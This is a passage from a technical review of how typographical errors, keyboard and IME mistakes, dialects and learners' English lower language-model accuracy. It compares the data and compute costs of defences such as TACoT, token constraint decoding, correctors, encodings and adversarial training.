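One wrong keystroke can therefore change a whole character. Missing the *m* turns 감 into 가, and hitting a neighbouring vowel key turns 감 into 검. Both results are valid syllables, so the text still looks well formed. Pressing the keys in the wrong order can leave loose letters, as in ㄱㅁㅏ기, which tokenisers trained on complete blocks handle badly.

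Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. They altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question, or removed the same share of the spaces, and left the answer choices unchanged. These are the August 2026 results in per cent, averaged over five levels of noise:

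| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Missing final consonant | Repeated letter | Letters out of order | Missing spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. At the highest level, it dropped by up to 10 points for the larger EXAONE model and up to 7 for Qwen3 4B. Random guessing would score 25%, so the 10-point drop removed almost half of the EXAONE model's lead over guessing.

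Lee and Lee conclude that size gives no protection, because the larger EXAONE model lost more accuracy than the smaller one when letters were out of order. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the larger model started with higher accuracy, so it had more to lose. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, both much more capable, showed the same pattern of losses.

Ordinary Korean users will mostly see smaller losses. Lee and Lee compared the typos they tested with about 730,000 real input errors. Of the keyboard errors, 43.5% involved missing spaces, which hardly affected the models. Only 3.9% had letters out of order, the kind that did the most damage to the EXAONE models.

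A typing error can have an even larger effect in Japanese. People usually type Japanese words in Latin letters, and software converts them into Japanese characters. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces a meaningless mixture of characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, October 2026) tested eleven models on 384 questions. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% with keystrokes out of order and to 54.2% with wrong keys.

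Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike lowered accuracy only to 60.5%. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", and the model still answered correctly. The test may understate the effect of these errors, because the program could replace only words on a short list, and many questions probably contained none of them.

### Reasoning only when a typo seems likely

Lee and Lee's defence, Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought (TACoT), lets the language model reason for longer when it detects a typo. TACoT does not retrain the model, edit the input or change how the model represents words.

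To build the detector, Lee and Lee compared the model's internal vectors for clean and misspelled questions. For each layer $l$, they calculated

$$J(l)=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{typo}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{clean}})+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{typo}})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector of a group and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ measures how widely its vectors are scattered. A high value means the two groups are far apart and each is compact. They chose the layer with the highest value and trained a simple linear classifier on its vectors. This is the only part that needs misspelled training text, and it uses only 176 clean questions and 176 misspelled ones.

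The detector also detects kinds of typo absent from its training data. Given a clean question and a misspelled one, it gave the misspelled one the higher typo score 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When only 5% of syllables were altered, it did so 79% to 85% of the time.

When the score passes a threshold, the model reasons step by step before it answers. Otherwise it answers directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the misspelled columns averaged over the four kinds of typo that alter letters:

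| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, always reasoning | Misspelled, direct | Misspelled, always reasoning | Misspelled, TACoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 45.2 | 39.3 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 49.7 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5 | 57.1 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 48.0 |

On misspelled questions, TACoT scores 0.8 to 4 points higher than answering directly. Its output is about 37% shorter than when the model reasons on every question. It still uses far more tokens than answering directly, because reasoning can take up to 1,024 tokens and a direct answer takes at most 8.

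Reasoning helps with clean questions as well as misspelled ones, and in three of the four models it helps more with the clean ones, which widens the gap between clean and misspelled text. It therefore does not seem to repair the damage from typos in particular. TACoT's gap is smaller partly because it does not use reasoning on most clean questions, which would also have benefited from it.

Lee and Lee tested the detector's choices by comparing it with a system that sends the same number of randomly chosen questions to reasoning. They used only questions that all four models had answered correctly in their clean form. Compared with random selection, the detector made almost no difference at the lowest noise level and added 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest. A developer who can let the model reason about every question would get better results that way and wouldn't need the detector.

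TACoT also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so it doesn't work with models that a company offers only through a programming interface.

### Correcting the prompt first

Lee and Lee also tried a Korean grammar corrector, KoGEC, which lowered accuracy on wrong-key typos for all four models, by up to 1.2 points. KoGEC could repair simple cases of loose letters, but it often missed typos that formed valid syllables. It turned one badly damaged question about accounting information into a fluent question about information in general.

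Warning a model about typos did little better. In Lee and Lee's tests, a warning changed scores on the exam questions by about a point at most. On Korean mathematics problems, it cut Qwen3 4B's accuracy on clean text from 34% to 18%. When Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a similar warning, its accuracy fell by 4 to 15 points in each of their four tests.

By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues got large gains by telling Qwen3 to remove noise first. Their noise consisted of invisible characters, which are easy to tell apart from the text, and removing them restores the exact original. With typos, the model has to guess the original, and Zhu and colleagues had already seen Llama 3.1 rewrite a passage so freely that it lost the answer. Asking a model to clean its own prompt is therefore most promising when the text is short and the noise is obvious.

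*Robustness of Prompting* (2025) reports more success with a two-stage method. Developers first generate altered examples and use them to create a prompt that corrects errors. A second prompt then guides the model through the corrected question. The paper reports that accuracy on arithmetic, common-sense and logic problems stays close to its level on clean text. Its tests include GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model than GPT-5.4, and the correction prompts are based on examples of the kinds of alteration the developers expected.

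### Restricting the answer

A model can also interpret a question correctly but lose marks because its answer is in the wrong form. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies small spacing irregularities, such as an extra space after "Answer:", and proposes a defence applied while the model generates its answer.

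The developer lists the allowed tokens, such as the letters A to D. At each step $t$, the model gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i^{(t)}$. The method subtracts a penalty $\gamma$ from tokens outside the allowed set $A$ and adds up the results:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_i^{(t)}-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[i\notin A]\right)$$

The token with the highest total becomes the answer. The constant $\tau$ scales all totals equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A probability can't exceed 1, so with $\gamma=1$ no forbidden token can score above zero, and the model practically always picks an allowed letter. The calculation needs no training and adds little computation per step.

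In June 2025, Yao and colleagues combined this with a prompt that names the permitted answers. On a common-sense test, the irregular spacing had cut Gemma 3 1B's score from 43% to 0%, and the combination brought it back above 40%. Llama 3.2 3B's score had fallen from 62.1% to 34.3% and recovered to 56.1%.

Gemma's score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, which suggests that it was not producing a valid letter. Token constraint decoding fixes that kind of failure, but it does not help the model understand a misspelled question. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits tasks with a short list of possible answers.

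### How a typo spreads through a model

Research on the internals of these models helps explain why partial repairs do so little. Zhu and colleagues found that the fragments of a misspelled word attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention. When they reduced the model's attention to odd tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic score fell by up to 31 points, apparently because the model needs the fragments to work out what the word was.

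The researchers then replaced parts of each model's computation on the misspelled text with the corresponding parts from the clean text. Restoring the clean word vectors recovered 56% of Llama's lost accuracy, while restoring only the clean attention pattern reduced accuracy further. Restoring both recovered 71%. With both restored, Gemma 2 and Mistral recovered about half of their losses, but Qwen3.5 showed no clear recovery. Each result comes from 100 arithmetic problems.

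In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) compared six kinds of alteration, including keyboard typos, random tokens, synonyms and shuffled text. They found that the ranking depends on the measure. At a rate of 30%, keyboard typos changed GPT-2's generated text more than random tokens did (0.80 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but random tokens raised the model's prediction error more (8.6 against 7.2). The rates are not directly comparable, since altering 30% of characters affects far more words than altering 30% of tokens. Even so, a study that reports only one of these measures could misjudge which alterations are most harmful.

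Chan and colleagues also restored the clean output of individual attention heads. The heads that helped most tended to copy earlier tokens into the prediction. This test works only on alterations that keep the number of tokens the same, which excludes most typos. The models were also small, comprising the four GPT-2 versions and two Qwen2.5 models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. In all six, substitutions chosen with the HotFlip method did more harm than random ones at the same positions, so deliberate errors are still more damaging than accidental ones, at least in small language models.

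### Dialects and learners' English

Non-standard grammar also lowers accuracy, and the loss is much greater for learners' English than for dialects. *Trans-EnV* (2025) converted benchmark questions into English dialects and second-language learners' English, then tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The largest drop was 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learners' English. On reasoning questions, the average drop was 4.7% for dialects and 22.6% for learners' English, compared with 1.3% and 10.9% on knowledge questions.

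Models built for reasoning, such as o4-mini, held up better in this May 2025 comparison, whereas turning on reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos. These findings may be compatible, because o4-mini differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. The type of error may also matter, since a model can usually follow an unusual verb form without working out which word the writer meant.

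*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) examined individual grammar rules by taking general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English and rephrasing them in other varieties. In Appalachian English, GPT-4o-mini still answered 94.9% correctly and Gemma 2B 88.9%. Using only questions the model had already answered correctly exaggerates the loss a little, because the model may not repeat a lucky guess. Leaving plural endings off inanimate nouns was among the rules that significantly lowered accuracy, so inflection still affects how well these models answer.

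These tests apply the grammar of a dialect or a level of learning, whereas MORPHEUS searches for the most harmful word forms. The tests are therefore better evidence about ordinary speakers than about attackers. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes a similar result from ReDial, a benchmark of over 1,200 pairs of reasoning and programming questions in Standard English and African American English. Many models did worse on the African American English versions.

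The same paper reports that converting Vietnamese dialects into the standard language improves translation and the classification of opinions. This form of input correction relied on more than 13,000 sentence pairs from all 63 provinces. A developer who wants to do the same for another dialect would first have to collect such pairs.

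## What each defence costs in data, training and use

In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan and colleagues argued for an encoding partly because earlier defences enlarge the training set or add a second model. Before release, a developer may have to generate extra training examples and run extra updates, in which the model learns from a batch of examples. Some defences also search for adversarial examples, which means running the model many times without training it. After release, a defence may add work to every query, and the developer may have to repeat some of the preparation for a new task.

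| Defence | Added examples | Added updates | Search | Added work per query | For a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typos in place of clean text | None | None | None | None | Train on typos again |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Four copies of each original | One long epoch | On evaluation data only | None | Repeat the epoch |
| Adversarial training with a fresh search | Varies | Varies | Repeated as the model changes | None | Repeat everything |
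| Word recogniser | For the recogniser | For the recogniser | None | A small network | Perhaps nothing |
| DISP | For the detector | For its two BERTs | Random sampling | One BERT and short runs of another | Perhaps nothing |
| BITE | None | None | None | A tagger and longer text | Ordinary fine-tuning on encoded text |
| Shared codes for typos | None | None | None | Looking up each word | Ordinary fine-tuning on encoded text |

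The extra examples are easy to produce and store, and most of the computation goes into training on them. MultiNLI has 392,702 training examples, and adding four altered copies of each brings the total to 1,963,510. A program can produce the copies by sampling, and an ordinary computer can store the full set.

### Counting the training examples

Let $N$ be the number of original examples, $E$ the number of epochs in ordinary training and $k$ the number of altered copies of each example. The table uses $E=3$, a common choice for BERT, and $k=4$, as in the experiments of Tan and colleagues:

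| Method | Examples processed | With $E=3$, $k=4$ | On MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $EN$ | $3N$ | 1,178,106 |
| Typos in place of clean text | $EN$ | $3N$ | 1,178,106 |
| Encoding | $EN$, each $r$ times as long | $3N$ | 1,178,106 |
| One extra epoch on the enlarged set | $EN+(1+k)N$ | $8N$ | 3,141,616 |
| Retraining on the enlarged set | $E(1+k)N$ | $15N$ | 5,890,530 |

Adversarial fine-tuning adds one epoch on the enlarged set to the three epochs of ordinary training. That extra epoch is as long as five ordinary ones, so adversarial fine-tuning processes 2.7 times as many examples as ordinary training and about half as many as full retraining.

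An encoding such as BITE keeps the number of examples the same but makes each one longer. The perplexity figures in Tan and colleagues' appendix imply that sequences from Wikipedia and books become about 19% longer with BERT's existing tokeniser. If the length ratio $r$ is 1.2 and computation grows in proportion to length, which is roughly true for short texts, three epochs take as much computation as $3.6N$ ordinary examples. To match the computation of adversarial fine-tuning, $r$ would have to reach 2.67, but in English it is always below 2.

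In the translation experiment, 45,000 updates took 24.6 hours both with and without BITE. However, each batch held a fixed number of tokens and BITE adds extra symbols to the text, so the model trained with BITE processed fewer sentences in the same time.

The encoding's advantage depends on $k$. With one altered copy of each original instead of four, adversarial fine-tuning would process $5N$ examples. If a developer altered only a fifth of the originals, it would process $4.2N$, not far above the encoding's $3.6N$. Tan and colleagues used four copies throughout, so their results don't show how much protection against altered inflections a smaller set would give.

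Belinkov and Bisk, and later Karpukhin and colleagues, trained on text with typos in place of clean text. This needs no extra updates, so the objection about enlarged datasets does not apply to it.

### What a search adds

The *forward pass*, one run of the model on one text, is a convenient unit for comparing searches with training. Training on an example takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass because it also requires computing gradients. The extra epoch of adversarial fine-tuning has $5N$ examples, so it takes about as much computation as $15N$ forward passes.

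Tan and colleagues judged MORPHEUS too slow to run on the whole training set. At 20 queries per example, the search would take $20N$ forward passes. Training for one epoch on the originals and one adversarial copy of each would add $6N$, bringing the total to $26N$. That is less than twice the compute of the method they chose, so for a classifier the search may be more practical than they suggest.

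Their judgement is easier to accept for translation. MORPHEUS scored translations by BLEU, so the model had to generate a whole translation for each query, which takes far longer than one forward pass. Repeating the search as the model changes would multiply the computing time further.

Searches for harmful word replacements are usually much slower than MORPHEUS. According to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, some need tens of thousands of forward passes for a single example. The paper's cheaper attack, A2T, saves time mainly in deciding which words to replace first. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures the effect, so a review of 262 words takes 262 forward passes before the first replacement. A2T estimates the importance of every word from one gradient computation:

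$$I(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of word $x_i$, and a large value means that small changes to that vector would change the loss a great deal. A2T also uses a smaller model to check that the altered text keeps its meaning. These are the times for attacking 1,000 film reviews:

| Search | Seconds |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler, with words ranked by gradient | 8,760 |
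| A2T | 5,988 |

During training, A2T generates adversarial examples before each epoch instead of before each update. It makes at most 200 queries per text and stops when it has adversarial versions of 20% of the training set. On film reviews, using 20% gave a more robust model than using larger shares.

With 20,000 reviews and three adversarial epochs, A2T needs 12,000 adversarial examples. At about six seconds each, finding them takes 20 hours, compared with 58 for TextFooler. The 200-query limit may shorten this, but failed searches add time. A2T's attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against ordinary BERT but only 12.7% against the adversarially trained version, so finding new examples takes longer as the defence improves.

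Almost all the extra computation in this method comes from the search. One clean epoch and three adversarial ones process $4.6N$ examples, only 15% more than four ordinary epochs. But if each successful search used all 200 queries, the searches would take $120N$ forward passes, nearly nine times as much computation as the training.

A search for typos, such as Abad Rocamora and colleagues' sampling method, can be faster because it doesn't need a list of synonyms or a model to compare meanings.

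### Paying once or with every query

Adversarial fine-tuning adds less compute in total than the corrector once a service has handled enough queries, because only the corrector adds work to each one. Suppose the corrector is as large as the task model and takes one forward pass per query. The extra epoch of fine-tuning takes $15N$ forward passes, so the two defences have added the same compute after $15N$ queries, or 5.9 million for a task the size of MultiNLI. A service with 100,000 queries a day would reach that point in about two months, and one with 1,000 a day in 16 years.

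This estimate leaves out the cost of training the corrector and assumes that it protects only one task. A more general version is

$$Q=\frac{3(1+k)NT-C}{c}$$

where $Q$ is the total number of queries at which the costs are equal and $T$ is the number of tasks, each with $N$ examples. $C$ is the cost of training the corrector, measured in forward passes of the task model, and $c$ is the cost of running it on one query. The formula assumes that queries are about as long as training examples and that computation costs the same during training and use.

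| Corrector | Break-even point | On MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the task model, already trained | $15N$ | 5.9 million |
| One tenth of the size, already trained | $150N$ | 58.9 million |
| 27 times the size, already trained | $0.56N$ | 218,000 |
| Same size, trained for three epochs on $N$ examples | $6N$ | 2.4 million |
| The same corrector, shared by ten tasks | $141N$ | 55.4 million in total |

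The break-even point depends mostly on the size of the corrector. The doubling that Tan and colleagues feared from a grammar corrector corresponds to $c=1$. A small network like the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues could have a much lower $c$, so many services would never reach the break-even point. With the largest rewriter that Gupta and colleagues tested (the 27-fold case in the table), a moderately busy service could reach it within days.

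A corrector shared across tasks needs training only once, but every query still has to pass through it. Sharing it across ten tasks therefore raises the break-even point only from 2.4 million to 5.5 million queries per task.

An encoding also adds work to every query. With $r=1.2$, training with BITE takes $10.8N$ forward passes, compared with $24N$ for ordinary training followed by adversarial fine-tuning. Each query then needs 0.2 more forward passes, ignoring the tagger, so the extra work cancels the training saving of $13.2N$ after $66N$ queries, or about 26 million on MultiNLI. Tan and colleagues are therefore right that their encoding needs less computation for training, but it could use more in total on a very busy service.

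The shared codes of Jones and colleagues largely avoid this overhead. Swapping one word for another should not lengthen the text, and looking up a word takes almost no computation.

### Cheaper training on perturbed vectors

Perturbing word vectors removes the need to search for altered texts, but it still takes several passes through the model. The method that Mądry and colleagues used for images, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), improves a perturbation over $K$ steps before each update. Every step requires a forward pass and a gradient computation, whereas ordinary training needs one of each per update. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) puts the increase in running time at about a factor of ten.

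Their own method, FreeLB, makes better use of the same steps. When a program computes how the loss depends on the word vectors, it can obtain the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD discards most of these parameter gradients, whereas FreeLB averages them and uses the result for a single update:

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,X+\delta_t,y)$$

Here $X$ contains the word vectors of a text, and $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps. The model learns from all $K$ perturbed versions, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. An earlier shortcut updated the parameters after every step, so each perturbation was computed for a slightly outdated model.

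FreeLB raised BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Like the method of Miyato and colleagues, it was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues did not test it on misspellings, and they concede it still has "significant overhead" compared with ordinary training.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, measured the overhead by training RoBERTa on three tasks with one graphics card. The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary training. Its last column gives accuracy on SST-2 under the TextBugger attack:

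| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Social common sense (SIQA) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31.5% |
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 34.2% |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 36.9% |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 44.8% |
| Adjusted temperature | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 59.9% |

The number of passes only roughly predicts these training times. Wang and Lin used five steps, so FreeLB should have taken about five times as long as ordinary training, but it took two to three times as long. PGD took four to ten times as long, so the software and the dataset evidently matter too.

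The two methods that perturb vectors gained only 3 to 5 points under this attack, despite the extra time. Label smoothing and the temperature method did better and add hardly any training time. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct label slightly less than 100% probability. The temperature method divides the model's raw scores by a number of about ten before computing the loss, and adjusts that number according to how uncertain the model is.

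The 59.9% may overstate the protection. Dividing the scores during training encourages the model to produce much larger scores. If the division is then dropped in use, the model could become so confident that changing a word hardly moves its probabilities. TextBugger uses those probabilities to find harmful changes, so it may miss changes that would work. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* warned of this kind of false robustness. Wang and Lin argue that their method corrects the problem, but both of their attacks rely on the model's probabilities. A test that tries every allowed typo would show whether the 59.9% is too high.

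Training time still affects what developers choose. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on judging the logic of arguments regardless of their subject. On a smaller model, FreeLB and a lighter method that penalises inconsistent predictions both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger model because the lighter method gave the same benefit without multiplying the training time.

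### How the cost grows with the model

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They used the GCG attack, which uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 20,000 examples. Then, in each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text.

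On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The five rounds process 5,000 examples, about 8% of the 60,000 processed in the original fine-tuning. A small number of examples chosen against the current model can therefore be enough, at least for this attack. Most of the computation goes into finding these examples, because each search computes gradients many times.

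Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but they took more computation in total because each round used more. So a developer who moves to a larger model can expect to need fewer adversarial examples but more computation.

Attackers can also respond by using more computation. For a model of a given size, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep succeeding on 2% of texts. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from classifiers and one type of attack, which adds tokens and is very different from typos.

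The protection also depended on where the attacker put the added tokens. Large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably protected when they appeared at the beginning. A developer would have to run more searches and do more training to cover that placement.

### What else a defence needs

Some requirements don't appear in a count of forward passes:

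| Defence | Perturbed training text | Task labels for that text | Part-of-speech tagger | Extra neural network in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random typos | Yes | Copied from the originals | No | No |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on inflections | Yes | Copied from the originals | During training | No |
| Word recogniser | Yes | No | No | A small one |
| DISP | Yes | No | No | Two BERTs |
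| ATINTER | Yes, found by a search | To guide the search | During training | A T5 rewriter |
| BITE | No | Not needed | During training and use | No |
| Shared codes for typos | No | Not needed | No | No |

Of these seven defences, only the two encodings use no perturbed training text. Hand-written rules and label smoothing, which are not in the table, also use none.

BITE and adversarial fine-tuning on inflections both need a tagger, so a developer would struggle to apply either method as published to a language without annotated text. Fine-tuning needs the tagger only for the training examples, while BITE runs it on every query.

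An encoding requires only ordinary fine-tuning for each new task, and the one from Jones and colleagues can be used with any kind of task model. A corrector, however, needs less retraining to handle a new kind of typo. Suppose a developer has ten tasks with $N$ examples each. Another epoch of adversarial fine-tuning on every task would process $50N$ examples, and retraining every task model on new shared codes would process $30N$. Retraining one corrector for three epochs would process $3N$, if $N$ examples are enough to train it.

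A corrector such as the one Zhou and colleagues built may also be the only choice for a developer who can't retrain the task model, for example because another company runs it.
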